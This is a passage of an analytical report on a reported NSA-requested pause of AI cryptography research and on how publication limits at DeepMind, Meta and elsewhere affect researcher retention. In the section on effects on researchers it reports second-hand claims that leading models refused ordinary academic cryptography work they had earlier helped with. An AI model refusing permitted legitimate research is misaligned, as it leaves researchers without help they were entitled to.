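| Anthropic | October | One of Reuters' two sources, in Geo News | No reply to Reuters; joint statement does not mention a pause |
| Google | November | Reuters' sources, in Geo News | No reply to Reuters |
| OpenAI | By 30 November | An internal message seen by The Information | Declined to comment on the message; referred Reuters to the joint statement |

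Several news organisations reported a pause within a week, and one of them had seen a written instruction, so at least some work very likely stopped. How much stopped is less certain. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Anthropic also announced its lattice results well after its pause reportedly began. It may have finished that work earlier, which would mean the pause applied to new research but not to the publication of all completed papers.

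The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping AI companies protect themselves from foreign spies while advancing research that improves national security (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies*, The Straits Times, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The reply does not contradict the main reports, because an agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general.

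### The rules under consideration

Two sources told Reuters that the NSA has shared three proposals with AI companies. People in the industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking findings made with AI. Commercial users would be less able to use AI models to find weaknesses in encryption.

The proposed first look would be a form of prepublication review, though Reuters did not report whether the agency could refuse publication. The proposed clearance rule would determine who could do the research. The proposed limit on commercial users would mainly affect people outside the companies, such as university cryptographers and security firms that pay to use the models.

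Reuters could not determine whether the government intends these to be formal requirements, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Employees of private companies often need clearances for sensitive government contracts, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled the spread of American technology.

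Existing laws seem a poor fit. A secrecy order applies only to a patent application, and a company that wants to keep a discovery secret need not file one. Export controls could limit what a company tells its foreign staff, but would not alone entitle the NSA to see findings first. Classification normally covers information that the government produces or controls, so it would be easier to apply if the small team worked under a government contract. A compulsory rule might also face the free-speech objection that Daniel Bernstein raised against export controls in the 1990s, which the courts never finally settled.

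The government may not need a law if companies do as it asks. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that wants to release its next model has a strong reason to cooperate on cryptography, even when the request is formally voluntary.

Reuters could not establish how widely the NSA plans to apply the rules, and nobody has said publicly whether they would cover universities or the foreign offices of American companies. Limits on commercial users would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what users ask them to do.

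### The effect on researchers

The evidence that the pause has harmed recruitment or slowed research is testimony, mostly anonymous. Both of Reuters' sources said AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. One complained that leading American companies were almost at a standstill just when attention had turned to possible weaknesses in long-established encryption. The sources may oppose the pause, and Reuters did not report how many people shared their view.

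By 8 December none of these reports had identified a researcher who had resigned, changed employer or moved abroad because of the pause. This is only weak evidence against the critics' prediction. Anthropic's pause had lasted about two months, and OpenAI's may have been shorter. People often take longer than that to find a new job. Researchers may also have expected the work to resume soon.

The rules could affect foreign researchers more severely, because classification might bar some of them from their own work, as one of Reuters' sources warned. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and if the NSA's rules took effect, the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff. Excluded researchers would lose the work even if they didn't mind secrecy, so their departure would be weak evidence of how much researchers value publishing.

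A clearance rule could also weaken the secrecy it was meant to protect, because a foreign cryptographer shut out of a project might take its methods to a university or company abroad. Employment contracts could forbid disclosure, but they would be harder to enforce in another country. The risk of disclosure is greatest with people who have already worked on the discoveries. People the companies would never hire pose less risk, but the companies would lose whatever they could have contributed.

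Grubbs had heard from colleagues that the companies' most capable models were refusing to help with ordinary academic research in cryptography, including some work they would readily have helped with a few weeks earlier. While Grubbs was writing, Anthropic announced further restrictions on the use of its models for cryptography. Grubbs accepted that the safety concerns were legitimate but thought the restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research in the field. The reports of refusals are second-hand and come from one side of the dispute, but anyone with access to the models could check them by repeating the requests.

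Such refusals could affect where academics choose to work. If a company lets its own cryptographers use its best model but blocks outsiders, a professor may have to join the company to keep up, and publish less. If the government bars even the companies' staff from using the models for this work, joining a company would not give the professor access, and the professor would have more reason to look abroad. Moving would help only if a foreign institution could offer a comparable model. Researchers in Europe who rely on the same American models would face the same refusals.

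### Two months of lost work

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and compared this with the estimated 90-day American lead over China. The comparison makes the loss look too large, because the 90-day lead is in the general ability of AI models, while the pause affected one use of them. Anthropic could continue to improve its models during the pause and return to cryptography with a better one. Its cryptographers could also have worked on other problems.

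The harm to defenders may matter more than the harm to the company. If a model would have found another flaw in October, the people who rely on the affected system have lost two months in which they could have replaced it. No one can say whether there was such a flaw. For the weaknesses already found, the government has told organisations to switch to post-quantum encryption, which they can do without knowing how the attack works. Secrecy is therefore less harmful here than it would be if engineers had to study the details to repair the flaw.

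### The arguments for government control

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a 6 December podcast. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work was done and "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, so his argument lends little support to similar control over other AI research.

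Altman was speaking about who should decide, not about whether a pause would work. His acceptance of the government's authority is notable because the head of a company under restriction might have been expected to resist it. But OpenAI depends on good relations with the government, so his public support does not show what its researchers think.

Theft is a more practical concern. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The NSA said on 8 December that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies, as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. If a company's security is poor, each new discovery gives spies more to steal, so a pause keeps the amount they could steal from growing.

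This fear justifies some of the measures better than others. Tighter security and a smaller team reduce the number of places where a spy could steal the findings. Giving the NSA a first look would not make a company's computers safer, and would put a copy of the findings in another organisation. Stopping the research prevents the theft of future discoveries but does not protect those already made. It also prevents the companies from finding out which other systems need replacing.

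### The arguments against restriction

Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy research institute, based part of his case on the government's record on encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Later, the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards agency withdrew the method after leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption.

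The Clipper Chip shows why outsiders need to be free to test encryption, since the government's experts had either missed the flaw or failed to correct it. The second case gives researchers a reason to distrust a rule that would let the NSA see their findings first. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting American communications, so it could be tempted to use a weakness before telling the people who need to fix it. In December 2026, though, it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Neither of Castro's examples shows that researchers leave when the government restricts their work.

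Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument approvingly in their joint statement, even though they had reportedly paused their own research. They added that testing models before release gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Reuters saw a hint of tension with the government in the statement. The companies have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but that does not affect whether Goldwasser's argument is right.

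### Would foreign companies do the work anyway?

Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Whether he is right depends on how soon a foreign company could make the same discoveries, and on what the United States could do before then.

The joint statement somewhat supports his view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that the discoveries did not depend on one exceptional researcher or lucky idea. A foreign company with an equally capable model might therefore find them too. But both companies were American and used unreleased models. The estimate of a 90-day Chinese lag may refer only to public models, in which case these companies could be further ahead. Turning a mathematical weakness into a working attack might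 also take more computing power than a foreign competitor could spare.

Foreign researchers now have a good idea of where to look. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer whose analysis Tsai quoted, studied the NSA's advice and concluded that it pointed to 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key encryption. He thought these curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, while RSA might still be safe for a time. Because the news came from AI companies and the NSA reported no great advance in quantum computers, he inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers. The companies have not named any algorithm, but if Valsorda's inferences are correct, the warning revealed far more than the missing physics papers that alerted Georgy Flerov in 1942.

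The government could hardly have avoided giving such clues, because organisations needed to know to change their encryption. A restriction can still be useful if it keeps the method secret while they do so. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the most important ones earlier. If a foreign company were 90 days behind, counting from the joint statement, it could find the weaknesses by early March, possibly before the two companies had finished and probably before many less prepared organisations had. If it were a year behind, secrecy could protect most of the transition.

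This calculation supports keeping existing discoveries secret more than it supports pausing further research. Keeping a known method secret gives defenders time, but a pause gives them no extra time to deal with undiscovered weaknesses, which a foreign company could find first.

Soghoian's claim that foreign companies would work "freely" is also doubtful. A Chinese company that found a way to break widely used encryption might have to hand it to its government and tell nobody else. American officials would see no foreign papers, products or announcements, and might wrongly conclude that their restrictions had worked. European companies could face pressure from their governments too, particularly if the United States asked its allies to adopt similar rules.

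The fear of theft and Soghoian's objection rest on opposite assumptions about what foreign researchers can do. China has most to gain from stealing the research if it cannot soon do the work itself, and in that case secrecy could preserve an American lead. If Chinese companies are only weeks from the same results, theft matters less and an American pause mostly delays American defenders. Officials may know which assumption is closer to the truth, but the evidence they have made public does not settle it.

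## Publication limits at Google DeepMind and other AI companies

AI companies were limiting publication for commercial reasons well before the NSA reportedly asked them to pause any research. If publication limits drive people away, the companies that introduce them should find it harder to keep and recruit staff.

### Apple's change of policy

In October 2015 Bloomberg reported that secrecy was hurting Apple's work on AI. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the company "off the scale in terms of secrecy", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015). Academics thought Apple's AI teams were cut off from outside research and even from one another.

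Bloomberg's article *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015) also described a recruitment problem. Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine learning centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said that top students choosing a job cared most about continuing to publish and staying active in the scientific community. That month Google announced a residency programme for people who wanted to do AI research and publish it.

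In December 2016, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, said at a leading conference that the company would start publishing its research to attract and keep talented staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). The first paper came out later that month. Its authors had submitted it on 15 November, as Reisinger (2016) noted in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, so Apple had apparently relaxed its policy before announcing the change.

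The decision shows that Apple's managers thought secrecy was driving recruits away. They were willing to reveal some findings to competitors, which is stronger evidence than an opinion in a survey. They may not have given up much, though. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) asked whether the policy would cover many findings or only those Apple considered safe to disclose.

Nobody seems to have measured whether Apple then hired better researchers. Comparing its recruits before and after 2016 would not settle this, because Apple could have raised its pay or expanded its AI work at the same time.

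### DeepMind's embargo

For years Google was much more open than Apple. In 2017 its researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, large technology companies had drawn academics out of universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing.

Google began to retreat from that promise in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jeff Dean, who had long led Google's AI research, told staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then Dean had run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge its Brain laboratory with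 DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014.

Two years later, a Financial Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) described stricter rules at the merged laboratory, citing seven current and former research scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release. Authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release findings that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals.

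DeepMind's rules combined an embargo with prepublication review, and reviewers could refuse to approve a paper. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that managers blocked some papers altogether, including papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, because they did not want to appear hostile. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. The company defended the rules as a balance between advancing the field and protecting its competitive interests, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

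One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and some researchers said they left because of the rules. These accounts support the critics' prediction more directly than anything yet known about the NSA's pause, but they don't include the number of people who left for that reason.

DeepMind's output was falling before the newspaper described the rules. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a company that employed two of four authors received credit for half a paper. The combined total for Google and DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have deliberately withheld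 papers, but also that it was shifting from pure research to building Gemini.

Publication also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities had no commercial model like Gemini to protect, so company secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

### Zeki's staffing figures

The most detailed figures on DeepMind's staff come from Zeki Data, a British data company, and appeared in Fortune in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In August 2026 Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and may have missed some eligible people.

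In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for each one who left. Its share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. This was the sharpest fall Zeki recorded for a major AI laboratory in any region.

The ratio of hires to departures can fall without any increase in departures. Suppose a laboratory hires 120 people and loses 10, a ratio of 12 to 1. The ratio would fall to 2 to 1 if departures rose to 60, or if departures stayed at 10 and hires fell to 20. Nolan gives no totals for DeepMind's hires and departures, so the fall could reflect more departures, slower hiring or both.

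DeepMind's regional share also depends on how many people its competitors hire. Across the sector, research and engineering hiring has grown by 23 per cent a year since 2022, according to Zeki. If it grew at that rate in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it would have been 1.86 times as high after three years:

49 ÷ 1.86 = 26 per cent

On this assumption, DeepMind's share would have dropped to about 26 per cent even if it had hired as many people as before. Market growth would account for about three-quarters of the fall, and the rest would reflect a drop of roughly 30 per cent in DeepMind's own hiring.

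DeepMind has continued to grow, but more slowly than its main rivals. Its research and engineering staff has increased by about 27 per cent a year, compared with 97 per cent at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic, which both started from a much smaller base. Rapid growth also raises a company's ratio of arrivals to departures, because it requires hiring many people.

### The timing of the decline

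Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's decline coincided with its stricter publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggested the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who care about research. The dates are compatible with this, but Nolan gives the ratio only at the start and end of a period of more than three years, so we can't tell whether it fell faster after the rules became stricter.

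It is also unclear when the stricter rules began. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that they were already in force, and ITdaily traced the change to the 2023 merger. The ratio of 12 to 1 dates from just after Dean's instruction to hold off sharing work, so it doesn't show that the first restriction was harmless. People need time to find another job, and DeepMind was only then joining Dean's department.

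Some researchers were leaving to start companies long before the embargo became public. Using LinkedIn profiles, Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, counted 16 former staff who had launched ventures in the 12 months to November 2023, up from seven the year before. The founders and other former staff Smith interviewed described slow product releases, low morale and doubts about the future of basic research. Smith did not report limits on publishing as a reason for leaving.

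DeepMind's employment contracts make the timing harder to interpret. They barred some departing staff from joining a competitor for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A researcher who resigned over the embargo in April 2025 might not have joined a rival until the spring of 2026, when the move could look like a response to events months after the resignation.

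Comparing researchers by specialty is more informative, because the embargo targeted generative AI. If it caused departures, DeepMind should have lost more language-model specialists than roboticists. Zeki found some sign of this. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2 per cent of those who left in the latest 12 months and 15.6 per cent of those who joined. DeepMind grew stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science.

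However, language-model specialists were also in great demand elsewhere, which could produce the same pattern without an embargo. Nolan calls the difference a net loss, but DeepMind may not have ended up with fewer of these specialists. For example, if it hired two people for every one who left, it would have lost 192 specialists and hired 312 for every 1,000 departures.

### Other reasons for leaving

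Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why so many colleagues had left. They mentioned large cash offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, poor morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Nolan's summary of their reasons does not include publication rules. Zeki drew the connection between those rules and the departures.

Unlisted shares were unusually attractive in mid-2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Their staff could hope for a much larger gain than employees of Google, whose shares already traded. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) listed four things top researchers weigh when they choose an employer, and freedom to publish was not among them. The four were money, computing power, the company's chance of leading the field, and whether its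 leaders would use that power responsibly.

By August 2026, DeepMind had also missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google responded that people regularly moved between technology companies.

These problems may have made each other worse. Company sources told Axios that low morale was one reason the model was late (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). If the publication rules lowered morale, they could have helped delay the model and so contributed to departures that employees blamed on missed deadlines. But this is only a possibility, since the engineers Nolan interviewed blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding.

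Other researchers objected to military work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees later signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June, citing the deal as the trigger. According to the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a proposal reached Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, but went unaddressed until Google signed. Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) that staff in London have also complained about legally binding limits on what they may say in public.

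DeepMind's shift from research to products is the hardest explanation for departures to separate from the publication rules, because Google made both changes to compete with OpenAI. A scientist who had to move from basic research to Gemini lost a favourite subject as well as some freedom to publish on it. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were entering a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

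The team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how disruptive the shift could be. DeepMind reassigned most of the original authors to other projects within a year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, moved to a group improving Gemini's coding and then left for Anthropic. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind. The Financial Times put the loss at nearly a quarter, but it counted only full-time DeepMind authors and covered more than one paper. The break-up of their team is a more obvious reason for these scientists to leave than an embargo on generative AI papers.

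Dean's departure also fits this explanation. Dean, the manager who had announced Google's first limits on sharing, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company in which Google will invest. He indicated that working outside a listed company would give him more freedom to concentrate on scientific discovery, which is a complaint about commercial pressure.

### Where the researchers went

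Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 60 per cent joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If researchers had left mainly to publish, we would expect them to choose universities or more open companies. The table shows Strauss and colleagues' count of generative AI papers alongside Zeki's figures.

| Company | Papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Hires for each departure | Share of DeepMind's leavers |
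|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | n/a |
| Meta | 64, probably an undercount | 3 (2025) | 21 per cent |
| OpenAI | 64 | 5.7 (2025) | 14 per cent |
| Anthropic | 62 | 22 (2025) | 25 per cent |

The company with by far the most papers had the lowest ratio, and Anthropic, with the fewest papers, had the highest. The gap in papers is partly due to size, because Google's total covers a much larger organisation. Meta's figure is too low because Strauss and colleagues collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's. OpenAI's output is also modest by another count, since *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) gathered 180 of the company's publications from 2015 to 2025, or about 16 a year.

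OpenAI's papers received an average of 278 citations each in Strauss and colleagues' data, compared with 131 for Anthropic's and 72 for Google DeepMind's. A scientist who wants recognition might therefore prefer OpenAI even if they could publish more papers elsewhere. The averages don't show how many researchers get to publish a widely cited paper there, or how many papers OpenAI held back.

Where the researchers went is evidence against the idea that they left in order to publish, but the embargo may still have made them easier to poach. If DeepMind's researchers had accepted lower pay in return for scientific freedom, as Stern's biologists did, the embargo took away some of that freedom. Some might then have taken the best-paid offer available, even from a company that published less.

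Google offered some people large retention and equity bonuses, and had earlier raised pay when Meta was making aggressive offers. We would expect a rich company to do this if its jobs had become less attractive, but Google would have had to match its rivals' offers even without a publication embargo.

### Meta and Yann LeCun

In 2025, Meta began requiring its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) to put work through an additional review before publishing it, as Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some researchers complained that this limited their scientific freedom. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*. Both statements could be true if the review delayed papers or discouraged authors without refusing anyone permission to publish.

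Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director and Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known critic. He considered resigning in September 2025, partly because Meta had appointed Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. He left at the end of the year.

LeCun publicly gave other reasons for leaving Meta. He wrote that he was starting a company, with Meta as a partner, to continue his research on "Advanced Machine Intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*). He had long argued that larger language models would not lead to human-level AI, while Meta was investing heavily in them. His company, AMI Labs, would build systems that learn by observing and interacting with the physical world, according to Fortune (2025).

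LeCun was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times, saying, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He also admitted that the test results Meta had published for its Llama 4 model were misleading. The publication review may have added to his frustration, but his main dispute was about which research to pursue and who should direct it.

Meta had already lost researchers when its publication rules were looser. More than half the researchers who wrote the paper on its first Llama model left within months of publication, and former employees said that FAIR, Meta's AI research division, was "dying a slow death" as the company favoured commercial teams, according to Fortune (2025). FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced her departure in April 2025, months before news of the extra review (Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach*,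 2025). Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October, so some of that autumn's departures were layoffs.

The review did not stop Meta from hiring DeepMind's researchers. In the year to August 2026, when both companies had already tightened their publication rules, Meta was the second most common destination for researchers leaving DeepMind. Meta's large pay offers evidently mattered more to these recruits than any difference between the companies' rules.

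### Open start-ups and secretive recruiters

Start-ups could in theory use openness to attract people disappointed by the large companies. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, urged European researchers to set themselves apart from the American giants through openness. There is little evidence yet of how well this works.

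Mistral AI, a French company that has released open-weight models, is the most promising example of a more open company attracting researchers from DeepMind. Arthur Mensch, one of its founders, left DeepMind because he found it "not innovative enough". Zeki named Mistral and Anthropic as the companies that gained most as DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa shrank. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so a company didn't need to release its weights to succeed in hiring there. Releasing a model is also different from letting staff publish how they made it.

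Companies that publish relatively little can attract many young researchers. At a leading machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, held mainly to share papers, a line of recent PhD graduates constantly surrounded OpenAI's booth, The Information reported. Those in line would not necessarily accept a job at OpenAI, but its hiring figures suggest that many people do.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is a more extreme case because it disclosed very little about its research. Within three months it had raised $1 billion with only ten employees, according to Reuters. It shows that a famous scientist with ample money can recruit for secret work. But a company that needs ten people can choose from the minority of scientists who do not mind secrecy. That group alone cannot staff a laboratory that needs thousands of people, or all the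 laboratories covered by a government rule.

Researchers who prefer open employers may also have fewer to choose from. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) found that AI companies were withholding key information. The queue at OpenAI's booth might therefore have been shorter if a more open company had offered the same pay and computing power.

### Losses to companies and to countries

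Most of the researchers known to have left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which are all American, so their departures hurt Google far more than the United States. How much Britain lost is less clear. Jumper and two AlphaFold colleagues worked in London before they joined Anthropic, but David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found a company in London that is now worth $5.1 billion. LeCun praised Paris as the right place for his next research, so France may have gained from his departure from Meta.

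Innovation in Britain and the United States could still suffer if other researchers no longer learn what DeepMind has found. Abildgaard predicted that the embargo would slow innovation for this reason, and doubted that DeepMind would release another project as important as AlphaFold so readily. No study has measured the effect. A six-month delay would probably do less damage than a refusal to publish, since others could eventually use the work, but nobody outside the company knows how many papers it has refused to publish.

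The transformer paper helped to create an industry, but it also gave OpenAI the design it used to challenge Google. A six-month embargo would hardly have changed that, because ChatGPT came out more than five years after the paper. To prevent it, Google would have had to keep the transformer secret for years and hope that nobody else invented it and that none of the paper's authors left.

DeepMind's recent record doesn't show that the embargo protected its lead. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, at least several months after the embargo began. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies on one firm's index of model performance. Google might have fallen further behind if it had published more, but its employees blamed product decisions, not leaks.

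Although a six-month embargo could delay OpenAI's access to a paper, it could not stop OpenAI from hiring the researcher who wrote it. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, rejoined Google in a deal worth more than $2 billion and then left for OpenAI in June 2026. According to Axios, researchers like Shazeer bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running very large experiments, which no paper fully conveys.

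## Limits on scientific exchange between the United States and China

Most of the researchers who left DeepMind joined American companies, but it is unclear how many moved to another country. There is much better data on researchers who have moved abroad as relations between the United States and China have worsened since about 2016. Most of the measures restrict people and collaboration, not papers. Scientists in the United States could still publish, and those who thought about leaving worried mainly about investigations and hostility. The evidence therefore shows how researchers respond to government pressure, but not how many would leave over a publication restriction alone.

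### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Few of the cases included charges under the espionage law. Many cases accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese posts or income while receiving federal research money. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were under open investigation, of whom two dozen faced criminal charges.

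The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had started its own investigations that August, when its director asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs.

The best-known defendant under the China Initiative was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The Department of Justice announced the end of the Initiative on 23 February 2022 but replaced it with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, as *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* notes.

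Under the China Initiative, prosecutors charged very few academics compared with the number who had reason to worry. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) counted 99,000 American researchers who collaborated with Chinese ones in 2018, about 4,000 for each academic charged. Their paper, *Scientific Isolation?*, also cites a 2021 survey of scientists at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 per cent had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason was to distance themselves from Chinese colleagues because of the Initiative.

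### Scientists who left

Xie and colleagues counted departures by searching a database of more than 200 million papers for authors with Chinese surnames who began their careers at American institutions and later gave only foreign addresses. The number leaving for any country rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published study. Departures increased by 75 per cent after the Initiative began. The share of departing scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021.

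The study's preprint gives yearly figures for moves to China alone.

| Field | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 110 | 196 | 298 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 279 | 416 | 639 |
| Life science | 294 | 393 | 478 |
| Social sciences and others | 32 | 57 | 75 |
| Total | 715 | 1,062 | 1,490 |

It is hard to blame the Initiative for the whole increase, because moves to China rose by 40 per cent in the three years after 2018 but had already risen by 49 per cent in the three years before. Throughout this period, China was increasing its spending on science and offering returning scientists prestige and good pay. Xie and colleagues think the Initiative gave scientists a further reason to leave, but they had no comparison group of similar scientists whom it did not affect.

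Opportunity in China and discouragement in the United States both seem to have influenced Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, China offered him a lavishly funded AI institute, while in the United States his ideas were marginal and his origins attracted suspicion.

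Far fewer scientists still returned to China than stayed in the United States, but many more had thought about leaving. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Junior staff and people with federal grants were the most likely to have considered it.

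The survey probably exaggerates the harm, as its authors acknowledge. People who felt the Initiative had hurt them were more likely to respond, and respondents knew the purpose of the survey. The Initiative was also only one cause of respondents' fear. Of those who felt unsafe, 67 per cent worried about government investigations and 65 per cent about anti-Asian hatred and violence.

Among respondents who had received federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for more, most of them because they feared legal liability for errors in forms and disclosures. A publication rule with criminal penalties and unclear limits could cause similar fear, though a review that could only delay a paper probably would not.

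### Leading AI researchers

Few of the best AI researchers of Chinese origin have left the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws on a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

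The loss was therefore about 2 per cent a year, during a period that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays. Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate had long stayed at a similar rate, so the political tension does not seem to have had much effect on whether this group stayed. However, the sample is small, and its members were already successful in 2019. Less established researchers may have found it harder to stay.

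Even a few departures can matter if the people are exceptional. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than $1 billion, and many American start-ups now build on its open-weight Kimi models or other Chinese ones. The others included another founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities.

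This evidence counts against the prediction of an exodus from AI. Most of these researchers stayed even though fear of investigation is probably a stronger reason to leave than a delayed paper. But they could still publish, and they worked at companies and universities that were among the best places in the world to do AI research. A publication restriction would take away part of that advantage.

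### Students who went elsewhere

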